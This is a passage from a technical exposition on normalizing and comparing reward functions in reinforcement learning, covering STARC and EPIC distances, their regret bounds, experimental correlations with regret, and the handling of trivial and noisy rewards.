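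Other work on learning preferences also reports losses as fractions of a range. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, simulated people who must choose between two options even when their priorities conflict. When the simulated people settled such cases by a coin flip, the learned decision rule lost on average 0.5% of the typical range between the best and worst choice. The average loss was 1.1% when they followed their most important decisive priority and 2.6% when they favored the option most like themselves. The largest loss on any single decision was 21%, 17% and 39%, respectively, of the largest range on any decision. Because the largest loss and the largest range can come from different decisions, a low-stakes decision that the rule gets completely wrong hardly affects this figure. *Learning from Acceptance* (2026) also rescales utilities,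 for a learner that chooses among thresholds. It divides each regret by the gap between an upper and a lower bound on utility, then multiplies a bound proved on the rescaled problem by that gap to return to the original units.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) leaves losses undivided and instead requires every reward to lie between 0 and 1. Its planning loss from $r$ to $r'$ is the most return one can lose under $r'$ by following a policy that is optimal under $r$. This loss still depends on scale, and the paper uses this to show that it violates the triangle inequality. If the loss from $r'$ to $r$ is 1, then the loss from $r'$ to $r/2$ is 0.5 and the loss from $r/2$ to $r$ is 0, so the last two losses add up to less than the first. Dividing each loss by the value range of the reward under which it is measured would make the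 losses from $r'$ to $r$ and from $r'$ to $r/2$ equal, which would remove this counterexample.

### Soundness and its constants

Skalse and colleagues call a reward distance $d$ sound if there is a constant $U$ such that, for every pair of rewards, worst-case regret is at most $U \cdot d(R_1,R_2)$. A small distance then guarantees small worst-case regret. They prove that every STARC metric is sound, and the proof shows where the scale normalizer enters. Let $x$ and $y$ be the standardized versions of $R_1$ and $R_2$.

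1. The distance step $m$ stays within constant factors of some norm $p$, so $p(x-y) \le K_m\, d$. If $m$ simply computes that norm, $K_m = 1$.
2. A small difference between rewards means a small difference between returns: $|J_x(\pi) - J_y(\pi)| \le K_p\, p(x-y)$ for every policy. For the maximum norm $K_p = 1/(1-\gamma)$, because the rewards differ by at most that norm at each step and the discounts add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$.
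3. Each of the two policies can be misjudged by this amount. Since $J_y(\pi_2) \ge J_y(\pi_1)$, the switch costs at most twice as much: $J_x(\pi_1) - J_x(\pi_2) \le 2K_pK_m\, d$.
4. Undoing the division multiplies the loss by the size of the canonical reward, so $J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le n(c(R_1)) \cdot 2K_pK_m\, d$.
5. To express the loss as a fraction of the value range, one needs a constant $K_s$ with $n(c(R_1)) \le K_s\,(\max J_1 - \min J_1)$. It exists because both sides are norms on the same finite-dimensional space.

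The result is $U = 2K_mK_pK_s$, where $K_s$ is the largest possible ratio of the scale normalizer to the value range. If the scale normalizer is the value range, the two sides in step 5 are identical and $K_s = 1$.

For the L2 norm, $K_s$ is 1 divided by the smallest width of the polytope of visit counts over the directions of canonical rewards. It is 0.1 in the one-state problem and 111 in the environment with a rare state. Since 0.1 is less than 1, having $K_s = 1$ does not by itself make the bound tighter. Dividing $T$ by 80 instead of 5.83 also makes every distance smaller, which offsets the larger constant. Dividing by the range has the advantage of keeping $K_s$ at 1 however rarely some of the agent's choices matter.

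The guarantee becomes much simpler if the value range serves as the distance step too. Split the loss into two parts:

$$J_x(\pi_1) - J_x(\pi_2) = \big[J_{x-y}(\pi_1) - J_{x-y}(\pi_2)\big] + \big[J_y(\pi_1) - J_y(\pi_2)\big].$$

The second bracket is at most 0, because $R_2$ ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$. The first bracket is at most the value range of $x - y$, which is now the distance. The left side is already a fraction of the range of $R_1$, so worst-case regret is at most the distance. This gives $U = 1$ for every environment and discount factor.

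The environment with a rare state shows why the distance step also matters. The rewards $C + D$ and $C - D$ favor different actions only in the rare state, and their worst-case regret is 0.0018. After L2 division they are 1.41 apart, the same as unrelated rewards. Dividing each by its value range of 20 doesn't change its direction, so the two are still at right angles under an L2 distance step. Using the value range for both normalization and distance gives a distance of 0.0018, which equals the regret.

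Skalse and colleagues also prove that, for each STARC metric, worst-case regret is at least some positive constant times the distance. Any two STARC metrics therefore stay within constant factors of each other in a given environment. Changing the normalizer can loosen the guarantee by a factor of a hundred or more if some choices rarely matter, but it cannot eliminate the guarantee.

### The three example rewards

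The value ranges of $T$, $F = (1, 1, -1, -1)$ and $S = (3, -1, -1, -1)$ are 80, 20 and 40, in the ratio 8:2:4. Dividing by 8, 2 and 4 gives

- $T$: (0.5, 0.125, −0.125, −0.5);
- $F$: (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5);
- $S$: (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25).

The table leaves out the common factor of $1-\gamma$ in the L2 distances.

| Candidate | L2 distance from T | Value-range distance from T | Worst-case regret under T |
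|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.530 | 0.750 | 3/8 = 0.375 |
| S | 0.530 | 0.625 | 5/8 = 0.625 |

Dividing by the L1 or L2 norm puts $F$ closer to $T$, while dividing by the largest absolute value puts $S$ closer. If we divide by the value range and use L2 for the distance step, $F$ and $S$ are exactly equally far from $T$.

The worst-case regret is lower for $F$ than for $S$. $F$ assigns equal reward to the first two actions, so someone guided by $F$ might switch from the first to the second and lose 3 of the 8 units between the best and worst action under $T$. Switching from the third action to the fourth loses the same amount. $S$ assigns equal reward to the last three actions, so someone guided by $S$ might switch from the second to the fourth and lose 5 of the 8 units. Randomized policies cannot increase either loss.

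When both steps use the value range, the distance is an upper bound on the regret. It equals the regret for $S$ but is twice the regret for $F$, so it still ranks $S$ first even though $F$ has the smaller worst-case regret. An upper bound can rank candidates wrongly if it is tighter for some than for others.

Whether $F$ is the better candidate depends on how the reward will be used. An agent that fully optimizes $S$ takes the first action, which is also best under $T$. An agent that fully optimizes $F$ might take either of the first two actions, and the second loses 3/8 of the range. Worst-case regret penalizes $S$ for a mistake among inferior actions, which matters only if the first action is unavailable or the optimization stops early. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is fairly strong and suggest that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances.

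### Opposite rewards that EPIC puts close together

EPIC has no such guarantee. Skalse and colleagues use a short construction to prove that EPIC is not sound, and neither is any distance built the same way from a norm of the canonicalized reward when the canonicalization removes only shaping.

1. Take a reward $u$ that matters in the given environment and scale it to an L2 norm of 0.01. The rewards $u$ and $-u$ order policies oppositely, so their worst-case regret is 1.
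2. Choose a component $z$ at right angles to $u$ that cannot affect any policy's return here. It could pay 1 and −1 for two equally likely next states, or assign rewards to impossible transitions. EPIC's canonicalization doesn't remove it.
3. Add the same large multiple of $z$ to both rewards, so that each sum has an L2 norm of 1.

The sums already have L2 norm 1, so dividing by that norm doesn't change them. They differ by $2u$, which has norm 0.02, and the EPIC distance is half of this, 0.01. Worst-case regret is still 1 because the added component doesn't change any returns. If $u$ had norm 0.0001 instead, the EPIC distance would fall to 0.0001 and the regret would stay the same. Therefore, no constant $U$ can bound the regret by $U$ times the distance for all such pairs.

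The problem is that the divisor is almost entirely the size of $z$, so dividing by it shrinks the part that determines behavior to almost nothing. Each sum has the same value range as $u$, since $z$ contributes nothing to it. Dividing by that range would magnify the disagreement instead of hiding it, and the soundness proof would work even with EPIC's canonicalization. But it would also magnify $z$, so the rewards $u + z$ and $u - z$ would end up extremely far apart even though they order all policies identically. Removing redistribution before dividing avoids both errors.

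EPIC can also assign a positive distance to two rewards that order policies identically in every environment, as Skalse and colleagues point out. In their example, an action can lead to two states. One reward assigns 1 to reaching the first state and 0.1 to reaching the second, while the other assigns 0.1 and 1. Both assign 0 to everything else. The action has a positive expected reward under both in any environment, so the two rewards differ only by a positive factor once the transition probabilities are known.

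### EPIC's own regret bound

Gleave and colleagues do prove a regret bound for EPIC, but with a different yardstick. If $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are optimal policies for rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$, then

$$J_A(\pi_A) - J_A(\pi_B) \le \frac{16K\,\|R_A\|_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A, R_B).$$

The constant $K$ measures how well the coverage distribution matches the two policies. Under either policy, the probability of making a particular transition at any given time is at most $K$ times that transition's weight in the distribution. With uniform weights, $K$ is at most the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

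This bound and the failure of soundness are compatible because the L2 norm of a reward can be far larger than its value range. In the construction above, the loss is small next to $\|R_A\|_2$ even though it is everything the agent could have lost. Skalse and colleagues extend the bound from optimal policies to all pairs, but still argue that the value range is the right standard. A loss of 1 is severe if the agent could have lost only slightly more than 1, however large the entries of the reward are.

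The bound can be loose even in simple cases. For $T$ and $F$ with equal weights on the four actions, $K$ is 4, the weighted L2 norm of $T$ is 2.92, and the bound is about 500. The value range of $T$ is only 80, and the actual loss is at most 30.

EPIC's advantage is that it applies to environments nobody has seen yet. Its canonicalization needs neither the transition function nor the starting states, so a single distance bounds regret in any environment with the same states, actions and discount factor, provided the coverage distribution gives enough weight to the transitions that matter there. Gleave and colleagues include transitions that are impossible in training because they might become possible after deployment. A component like $z$ that is irrelevant in one environment could determine the best policy in another, so a distance meant for both cannot discard it.

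Skalse and colleagues reply that the dependence on dynamics is not a meaningful limitation, because their value-function canonicalization needs only samples of transitions, and these can be collected in any new environment where the reward will be used. This argument is convincing if the new environment is available for testing. If someone must approve a reward before knowing where it will be used, EPIC's bound is weak but still applies, while a value range computed in the training environment could be wrong by any factor.

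### The costs of computing it

Finding the value range means solving two planning problems for every reward, one for the best policy and one for the worst. Finding the worst policy is the same as finding the best policy for $-R$. This takes little compute in small environments. Skalse and colleagues do it by value iteration, a standard exact planning method, to measure regret in environments with 32 states and 4 actions. In large environments it means training two agents per reward. Gleave and colleagues proposed comparing rewards directly because training takes a lot of compute and can fail even when the reward is good, so a normalizer that requires training loses much of the benefit of direct comparison.

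The result also applies to only one environment and one distribution over starting states. If the agent in the two-state example starts in the rare state instead of the common one, the value range of $D$ rises from 0.018 to 2.018, a factor of 112. The canonical reward of $D$ and all its entrywise norms stay the same.

If training finds only approximately extreme policies, the estimated value range is too small, because the best policy found earns no more than the true maximum and the worst earns no less than the true minimum. This assumes accurate estimates of their returns. Picking the highest of several noisy estimates can push the range up instead. Suppose training on $T$ settles on the second action and misses the first. The range then appears to be 50 instead of 80, and every entry of the standardized reward is 1.6 times too large. The L2 distances from $T$, again without the common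 factor, become 0.600 for $F$ and 0.714 for $S$. The training failure alone makes $F$ appear closer to $T$, when the two should be tied. Regrets computed with this range would also be 1.6 times too large.

The size of this error can vary from reward to reward, since some are harder to optimize than others. Shaping doesn't change the true range but can change what a training algorithm finds, so two equivalent rewards might get different divisors. Training on the canonical rewards avoids this problem to the extent that one can compute them accurately. An upper limit on the value range is easy to compute. It is the largest entry of the canonical reward minus the smallest, divided by $1-\gamma$. This limit equals the true range in the one-state problem, but for $D$ it is 20, while the true range is 0.018.

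In a small, fully known environment, one can compute worst-case regret directly instead of the distance, by solving a linear program whose variables are the visit counts of the two policies. Unlike the distance, regret is not symmetric. The worst-case regret of following $F$ is 0.375 when judged by $T$, while that of following $T$ is 0.6 when judged by $F$. The value-range distance between $F$ and $T$ is 0.75 in both directions, which is an upper bound on both regrets.

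## How well each normalization predicts regret

A sound distance bounds worst-case regret but can still be useless. For example, suppose a distance is 0 for two rewards that order policies the same way and 1 for every other pair. This distance is sound with $U = 1$, because worst-case regret never exceeds 1 and is 0 when the orderings agree. But it puts a reward with one tiny mistake as far from the true reward as the true reward's negative.

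Skalse and colleagues exclude such distances with a second condition, completeness. A distance $d$ is complete if it meets two requirements. There must be a positive constant $\ell$ such that worst-case regret is at least $\ell \cdot d(R_1,R_2)$ for every pair of rewards, and $d$ must be 0 whenever both rewards are trivial. The first requirement means that two rewards with low worst-case regret cannot be far apart. Every STARC metric is complete, and the proof is geometric.

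1. Standardized rewards lie on a closed convex surface around the origin. If two of them are $d$ apart, the angle $\theta$ between them is at least some constant times $d$. The more elongated the surface, the smaller this constant, and the scale normalizer determines the surface's shape.
2. The polytope of visit counts contains a ball of some diameter $\varepsilon$. On opposite sides of this ball there are two policies that $R_2$ ranks equal but $R_1$ does not.
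3. Switching from the better of these policies to the worse costs nothing under $R_2$. Under $R_1$ it costs the size of the canonical reward times $\varepsilon \sin\theta$. (This assumes that both rewards have first been projected onto the space in which the polytope lies, which shrinks angles by at most a constant factor.) Dividing by the value range gives the bound.

If two distances are both sound and complete, worst-case regret lies between $\ell_1 d_1$ and $U_1 d_1$, and also between $\ell_2 d_2$ and $U_2 d_2$. It follows that

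$$\frac{\ell_2}{U_1}\, d_2 \;\le\; d_1 \;\le\; \frac{U_2}{\ell_1}\, d_2.$$

Mathematicians call such distances bilipschitz equivalent. Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve substantially on STARC metrics. They are right about which pairs of rewards have distance zero and about how distances shrink as two rewards approach each other. But the constants can be large, so equivalent metrics can still differ a lot at ordinary distances.

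An environment with 32 states and 4 actions, for example, has 32 × 4 × 32 = 4,096 transitions. The L1 norm can then be anywhere from 1 to $\sqrt{4{,}096} = 64$ times the L2 norm, and from 1 to 4,096 times the largest absolute value. Part of this spread is harmless, because a factor shared by all rewards only rescales every distance. If the canonicalization subtracts the value of the uniformly random policy, it repeats each state-action entry 32 times, and the entries for each state sum to zero. The L1 norm is then at least 8 times the L2 norm and at least 64 times the largest absolute value. Changing the divisor from L1 to L2 can still stretch one pair's distance relative to another's by up to a factor of 8, and changing it from L1 to the largest absolute value can do so by up to a factor of 64. We therefore cannot use the theorem to choose a normalizer.

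### The test in random environments

Skalse and colleagues compared the options in 192 random environments, each with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. In a typical environment, each action almost always led to one of about five states, and the others each had a probability of around one in ten billion.

To make a reward, they drew an independent normal number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each of the 4,096 transitions. They then applied some random changes:

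- with probability 20%, they set every entry below 3 to zero, which leaves five or six rewarded transitions on average;
- with probability 70%, they multiplied the reward by a random number between 0 and 10;
- with probability 30%, they added a constant between 0 and 10;
- with probability 50%, they added random potential shaping.

Two rewards made this way are almost always nearly at right angles, so almost all distances between them would be large. To get closer pairs as well, Skalse and colleagues moved from the first reward $R_1$ to the second in 16 equal steps and compared $R_1$ with the reward at each step. With 16 starting pairs in each of 192 environments, this gave 192 × 16 × 16 = 49,152 comparisons.

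They measured regret using the optimal policies of the two rewards. If $\pi_1$ is optimal for $R_1$ and $\pi_i$ for the reward $R_i$ at step $i$, the regret is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_i)}{\text{value range of } R_1}+\frac{J_i(\pi_i)-J_i(\pi_1)}{\text{value range of } R_i}\right].$$

Value iteration found the best and worst policies, and 32 simulated episodes, each from a different starting state, gave estimates of their returns. The environments are small enough to compute the returns exactly by solving linear equations. Simulation adds noise to the regret, which probably lowers all the correlations somewhat.

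The experiment covered 222 distances, almost every combination of six canonicalizations (including none), seven scale normalizers (including none) and six distance steps. Skalse and colleagues report 223 because they also count the regret itself. The table gives the correlation with regret for some of these distances.

| Divisor | Distance step | Value-function canonicalization | EPIC's canonicalization |
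|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | L1 | 0.873 | 0.814 |
| L2 | L2 | 0.856 | 0.778 |
| Largest absolute value | Largest absolute value | 0.756 | 0.554 |
| Weighted maximum | Largest absolute value | 0.816 | 0.052 |
| None | Any of the six | 0.140 to 0.171 | 0.122 to 0.184 |

Distance predicts regret worst when the division is left out. Canonicalization is linear, so without a divisor the distance from $R_1$ to the reward at step $i$ is $i$ times a fixed length. This distance increases along each line, as regret tends to. But the fixed length depends on the random multipliers between 0 and 10, and multiplying a whole reward by a positive number does not change its optimal policy.

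The canonicalization matters too. With L2 in both steps, replacing EPIC's canonicalization with the value-function one raised the correlation from 0.778 to 0.856. The value-function canonicalization did better in 40 of the 42 combinations of divisor and distance step, and eight of the ten best distances used it. DARD, which Wulfe and colleagues designed to rely less on impossible transitions than EPIC does, reached only 0.782 in its original L2 form.

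### Changing only the divisor

The first table mostly changes the divisor and the distance step together. To see the divisor's effect alone, we can hold the distance step fixed and read down a column. These correlations all use the value-function canonicalization.

| Divisor | L1 distance | L2 distance | Maximum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.873 | 0.870 | 0.749 |
| L2 | 0.804 | 0.856 | 0.858 |
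| Largest absolute value | 0.708 | 0.723 | 0.756 |

Dividing by the L1 norm is best with an L1 or L2 distance, and dividing by the L2 norm is best with a maximum distance. Dividing by the largest absolute value is never best, and its correlation is about 0.15 lower than L1's in the first two columns. L1's advantage is less stable under EPIC's canonicalization, where changing the divisor from L2 to L1 with an L2 distance lowers the correlation from 0.778 to 0.647.

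The way the rewards were made explains some of this. For rewards whose entries are all normal noise, with 128 state-action pairs, the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm varies by only 2% or 3% between draws, so the two divisors are nearly interchangeable. The gaps between them must come largely from the rewards with only a few nonzero entries. The largest absolute value depends on a single entry, and it varies by more than 10% between noise rewards of the same typical size. This variation has little to do with how the rewards order policies.

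Skalse and colleagues give no error bars for these correlations, and the 16 comparisons along a line all share the same $R_1$. If we count only the 3,072 starting pairs as independent, a correlation near 0.87 has a standard error of about 0.004. All the distances were tested on the same pairs, so the differences between their correlations are more precise than that, but the gap between 0.873 and 0.870 means very little. The gap of 0.017 between using L1 throughout and using L2 throughout is probably real for these environments, but it is less than a quarter of what EPIC gains by switching canonicalization.

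### Why some combinations collapse

The correlation of 0.052 in the first table comes from using a divisor that weights transitions by their probability and a distance step that doesn't. Other combinations of this kind also correlate poorly with regret. When the canonicalization subtracts the value function but doesn't average over next states, dividing by weighted L1 and measuring distance with plain L1 gives a correlation of −0.035. Using weighted L1 in both steps raises it to 0.867.

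The likely cause is the rewards with few nonzero entries. Only about 16% of transitions have more than a negligible probability, so a reward with five or six nonzero entries has, on average, less than one on such a transition. About two in five of these rewards should have none. Suppose a reward's only nonzero entry is a 3 on a transition with probability $10^{-10}$. Its weighted L1 norm is $3 \times 10^{-10}$, and dividing by this turns the 3 into ten billion. An unweighted distance step counts that entry in full. A few distances of this size are enough to ruin an ordinary Pearson correlation, even if the distance works well for all the other pairs.

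This also explains a failure in which both steps use weights. The reward in the example has a weighted L2 norm of $\sqrt{9 \times 10^{-10}}$, or $3 \times 10^{-5}$, because the L2 norm takes the square root of the probability. After division by the weighted L1 norm, its weighted L2 length is 100,000, while that of a dense noise reward is about 0.1. Without averaging over next states, dividing by the weighted L1 norm and then using a weighted L2 distance gives a correlation of −0.037. Dividing by the weighted L2 norm and then using a weighted L1 distance gives 0.784, because the small weighted L1 norm is then in the numerator instead of the denominator.

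EPIC's canonicalization reduces the effect because it subtracts a state's average reward from every transition out of that state. This leaves small nonzero values on likely transitions and keeps the weighted norm away from zero. But when a reward is concentrated on near-impossible transitions, the plain maximum can still be more than a hundred times the weighted maximum, which is enough to produce the 0.052. For a dense reward, the plain maximum is only two or three times the weighted maximum.

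Averaging over next states prevents the collapse, because weighting then changes the L1 and L2 norms only by a common factor. The weighted and unweighted versions have the same correlations to three decimals.

Using an unweighted divisor with a weighted distance step did no harm here. The best distance, at 0.876, divides by plain L1, measures with weighted L1 and doesn't average over next states. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the weights may have much the same effect as removing redistribution, since they discard impossible transitions. But the test favored this combination, because dense rewards had entries of the same typical size on possible and impossible transitions. This made the plain norm a good estimate of a reward's size on possible transitions. That may not hold for fitted rewards, which have spurious values on impossible transitions.

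### What the experiment leaves open

Skalse and colleagues did not test the value range as a normalizer. They could easily have included it, since they had already estimated it for every reward as a denominator in the regret. Whether its theoretical advantages lead to better predictions is therefore unmeasured. The random environments may also have been poorly suited to detecting a difference. Every starting state was equally likely and the transitions were random, so few states should have been visited as rarely as the rare state in the earlier two-state example.

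The experiment also omits the canonicalization that minimizes the L2 norm, which Skalse and colleagues judged too computationally demanding. Skalse and Abate later combined this canonicalization with division by the L2 norm and half the L2 distance to form their standard STARC metric for theoretical work. That metric has tight guarantees, but the experiment does not show how well it predicts regret.

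Four out of five rewards were dense noise, with an unrelated number for each transition. People usually write more structured rewards, such as ones that are zero almost everywhere with a bonus at the goal, or that change smoothly with distance. The choice between L1, L2 and the maximum matters most when some rewards are concentrated and others flat, so a more varied set of rewards could widen the gaps between the divisors or change their ranking.

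Which normalizer predicts regret best could also depend on how regret is defined, because the experiment's definition covers only optimal policies. For the earlier example rewards, that regret would be 0 between $T$ and $S$, and 0 or 0.19 between $T$ and $F$, depending on which of $F$'s two top actions an optimizer of $F$ picks. Worst-case regret under $T$, however, is lower for $F$ than for $S$. Since the normalizers also disagreed about which candidate is closer to $T$, a test based on worst-case regret might rank them differently. Skalse and colleagues call their experiments indicative, not conclusive, about which STARC metric works best.

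### Evidence from larger environments

In the Reacher test, which uses a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues checked only whether the distances came out in a sensible order and did not measure regret. Because of noise, even the shaped copy of the true reward had a distance of 0.897 instead of 0.

Another reward in the test adds a second target to the true reward, with a weight of 0.2. If the added term is no larger than the true reward before weighting, it can rotate the canonical reward by at most about 12 degrees, so the exact distance is at most about 0.2. The estimated distance was 1.257, compared with 1.378 for a random reward. With this error, the estimates still rank the two rewards correctly, but they put a nearly correct reward only 0.12 closer than a meaningless one. Skalse and colleagues also built a reward that matches the true one on possible transitions and is random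 on all others. It would have tested the removal of redistribution directly, but they report no distance for it.

Later work has mostly kept the divisor fixed and changed the canonicalization. Nyanhongo and colleagues always use the Pearson distance, so they divide by the standard deviation. They focus on data that covers only a small share of the transitions, because EPIC's canonicalization averages over many transitions that such data lacks. In a simulation with eight states and one action, they gave every transition a reward of 1 plus random shaping, so the canonical reward should always have been zero. Across 1,000 runs, the standard deviation of one of its entries was 0 with complete data, 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing, and 7.36 with about 77% missing.

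SRRD is a canonicalization that averages mainly over next states that follow one another in the data and adds terms to cancel the remaining shaping. The researchers who proposed it tested it on 20 × 20 grids by comparing a reward with a shaped copy of itself. When the agent could move only to adjacent cells, the data covered less than 10% of all transitions. EPIC then did almost as badly as no canonicalization, while SRRD's distances were much closer to the correct value of zero. Leftover shaping enters both the divisor and the distance, so choosing a better norm would not remove it.

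Nyanhongo and colleagues did not measure regret in these tests. They proved a regret bound for SRRD of the same form as EPIC's, with a constant of 32 in place of 16. They tested the distances in practice by using them to identify which agent had produced a set of trajectories, comparing the corresponding reward with labeled ones. Averaged over 28 combinations of task and reward type, accuracy was 67.3% without canonicalization, 69.9% with EPIC and 73.6% with SRRD. They left out the value-function canonicalization because computing value functions can take about as much computation as the policy learning that direct comparison is meant to avoid. As a result, the method that did best in the random environments has not been compared with SRRD.

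In the most direct test on realistic tasks, EPIC distance had almost no overall correlation with how well the trained policy scored. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* followed rewards through repeated redesign on MT10, a set of ten robot-arm tasks, and on simulated control tasks in MuJoCo. For each round's best reward, it reports the EPIC distance to the benchmark's own reward and the trained policy's score. The rank correlation between distance and within-task score rank was −0.08 on MT10 and +0.08 on MuJoCo, though on individual tasks it reached 0.4 in either direction. By comparison, EPIC's correlation with regret was 0.778 in the random environments.

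Several differences could account for this. The random environments included many pairs that were close together by design, whereas redesign did not move the rewards toward the benchmark's reward. A regret bound is uninformative when all the rewards are far from the true one, since a reward can rank most policies wrongly and still rank a good policy first. The scores also depend on training, which some rewards make easier than others. The distances came from only 1,024 transitions of a competent policy, with 128 samples for the canonicalization, so they could miss errors in states that such a policy never visits. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends distances for judging reward models without training a policy, and treats a lower EPIC distance to the true reward as a sign of a better model. On these tasks, that rule would have barely helped to choose the reward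 that trained the best policy.

Some researchers avoid choosing a divisor by comparing rankings. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) evaluates learned rewards with TAC, a score for how well two rewards agree in ranking a set of trajectories. It uses TAC because training policies in its environments takes a lot of compute and finding optimal ones is intractable. Multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the ranking unchanged, so TAC needs no scale normalizer. However, rankings don't show how much return is gained or lost when two trajectories change places.

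## Constant and nearly constant rewards

Dividing by the scale normalizer fails for trivial rewards. The simplest trivial reward is the same number $c$ on every transition. Gleave and colleagues point out that if the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, this reward is pure shaping, because a potential of $\Phi = c/(\gamma-1)$ in every state gives $\gamma\Phi - \Phi = c$. Canonicalization, including EPIC's, therefore turns it into the zero reward. Every norm of the zero reward is 0, so the division would be 0/0.

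The argument needs the discount. With $\gamma = 1$ a constant potential adds nothing, so it cannot produce a constant reward.

For a constant reward to be trivial, every policy must also collect it for equally long, as happens when all episodes have the same length whatever the agent does. Suppose each step gives a reward of 1 until the agent reaches a terminal state, then nothing. The agent collects more reward by delaying the end. If each step gives −1 instead, it does better by finishing quickly. The potential must be zero in terminal states, so shaping that removes the 1 from ordinary steps leaves a nonzero reward on the last one. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a potential of −10 elsewhere, the shaping term is 1 on ordinary steps and 10 on the last. Subtracting it leaves 0 on ordinary steps and −9 on the last, so a reward of 1 per step is equivalent to a penalty of 9 for ending the episode.

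### Rewards that vary but are still trivial

A reward can vary between transitions and still be trivial if the agent's actions don't affect the reward it collects. Gleave and colleagues describe an environment that moves to a random state regardless of the action. All policies then have the same expected return, provided the reward depends only on the states.

Skalse and colleagues use a more extreme example to show that Wulfe and colleagues' distance, DARD, is not complete. The environment cycles through three states in a fixed order, whichever of two actions the agent takes. Two rewards both give 0 on every possible transition, so every policy has a return of 0 under both. They differ on the impossible transitions, where one gives 1 for the first action and the other gives 1 for the second.

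The value-function canonicalization and the one that minimizes an L2 norm map all trivial rewards, including these, to zero. EPIC's canonicalization removes only shaping. If we weight all 18 transitions equally, it subtracts 1/3 from every entry of both rewards, which leaves them with a correlation of −0.5 and an EPIC distance of 0.87. The DARD distance with $\gamma = 0.9$ is 0.998, almost the distance of 1 between opposite rewards, even though no choice matters under either reward. If we restrict the coverage distribution to possible transitions, both canonical rewards are constant on the sample, so the correlation is undefined and neither distance can be computed.

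### Where to put the zero reward

Division does not determine where a trivial reward belongs, so a convention is needed. STARC metrics leave it at the origin. When the distance step measures the angle between two rewards, Skalse and colleagues set the angle between the zero reward and any other reward to 90 degrees, and between the zero reward and itself to 0. Pearson correlation, which amounts to dividing by the L2 norm, has no such convention. For a trivial reward, its denominator is zero and standard software returns an error value.

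| Distance | Zero reward to any other | Unrelated rewards | Opposite rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 in both steps | 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Angle | 90° | 90° | 180° |
| EPIC | undefined | 0.71 | 1 |

When the L2 norm is used both to normalize rewards and to measure the distance between them, a trivial reward is closer to the true reward than an unrelated one is. It is as far away as a reward at an angle of 60 degrees, which has a correlation of 0.5 with the true reward. A method that always outputs a constant would therefore score better than one that outputs random numbers. Skalse and Abate, who halve the L2 distance, call a distance of 0.5 very large and describe rewards that far apart as nearly orthogonal. On their scale, however, orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart, and 0.5 is the distance between rewards at 60 degrees, as well as between the zero reward and any non-trivial one.

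The L2 and angle conventions both set the distance from zero to every non-trivial reward to half the distance between opposite rewards. If zero is equally far from all non-trivial rewards, this is the smallest distance the triangle inequality allows, because going from a reward to its opposite by way of zero cannot be shorter than going directly. A larger distance would also satisfy the inequality.

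Regret gives a reason to consider an alternative to the L2 convention. Suppose we choose a policy using a trivial reward and evaluate it using a non-trivial one. The trivial reward ranks all policies equally, so it permits a switch from the best policy to the worst, and worst-case regret is 1. Following the opposite reward gives the same worst-case regret, yet the L2 convention puts that reward twice as far away. If we instead evaluate with the trivial reward, the loss and the value range are both 0. Skalse and colleagues avoid dividing one by the other by writing soundness as "loss ≤ $U$ × value range × distance", which then reads 0 ≤ 0. Because the distance is symmetric, soundness requires it to be large enough to bound the regret of 1 in the first case. Completeness similarly has a separate clause for two trivial rewards, because with a value range of 0 its main inequality would hold however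 far apart they were.

Worst-case regret assumes the worst possible tie-breaking, but an agent with no preference could also act at random. Under the earlier example reward $T = (4, 1, -1, -4)$, acting at random loses half the value range, while optimizing the opposite of $T$ loses all of it. Putting the zero reward halfway between a reward and its opposite therefore fits $T$, but it fits $S = (3, -1, -1, -1)$ less well, because acting at random there loses three quarters of the range.

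### Why the distance must jump at zero

No convention can make the distance continuous at zero. Let $d$ be any distance that ignores positive scale factors and obeys the triangle inequality.

1. For every $\varepsilon > 0$, $d(R, \varepsilon R) = d(R, R) = 0$.
2. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, $\varepsilon R$ approaches the zero reward. If $d$ were continuous there, $d(R, 0)$ would be the limit of $d(R, \varepsilon R)$, which is 0.
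3. This holds for every reward, so $d(R_1, R_2) \le d(R_1, 0) + d(0, R_2) = 0$ for every pair.

A scale-invariant distance that is continuous at zero is therefore zero everywhere. The proof uses neither a norm nor a canonicalization, so replacing either one cannot avoid this result. Policy orderings and regret also change abruptly at zero. An agent guided by $\varepsilon T$ orders all policies correctly for every $\varepsilon > 0$, but at $\varepsilon = 0$ it ranks them all equally, and worst-case regret under $T$ jumps from 0 to 1.

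An error of size $e$ in a canonical reward of size $n$ changes the standardized reward by at most $2e/n$, with all sizes measured in the norm used for normalization. Division is therefore stable when $n$ is well away from zero, but $n$ can be small.

### Division magnifies noise

Suppose the true reward in the one-state problem is (1, 1, 1, 1), and two people estimate it as (1.02, 0.99, 1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00, 1.02, 0.99). No entry is off by more than 2%. Subtracting the means leaves (0.02, −0.01, 0, −0.01) and (−0.01, 0, 0.02, −0.01), which are 0.037 apart. After L2 division they are 1.53 apart, farther than unrelated rewards. Canonicalization removed the constant that the estimates shared, and the division enlarged what was left about forty times.

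The distance between two estimates is more predictable in larger problems, because independent errors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other. In an environment with 32 states and 4 actions, canonical rewards have 96 free dimensions. If two estimates of a trivial reward have independent errors spread evenly over these dimensions, they will usually be between 1.26 and 1.55 apart.

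The effect sets in well before a reward becomes trivial. If two estimates share a true canonical reward of size $n$ and have independent errors of size $e$, the cosine between them is about

$$k \approx \frac{n^2}{n^2+e^2}.$$

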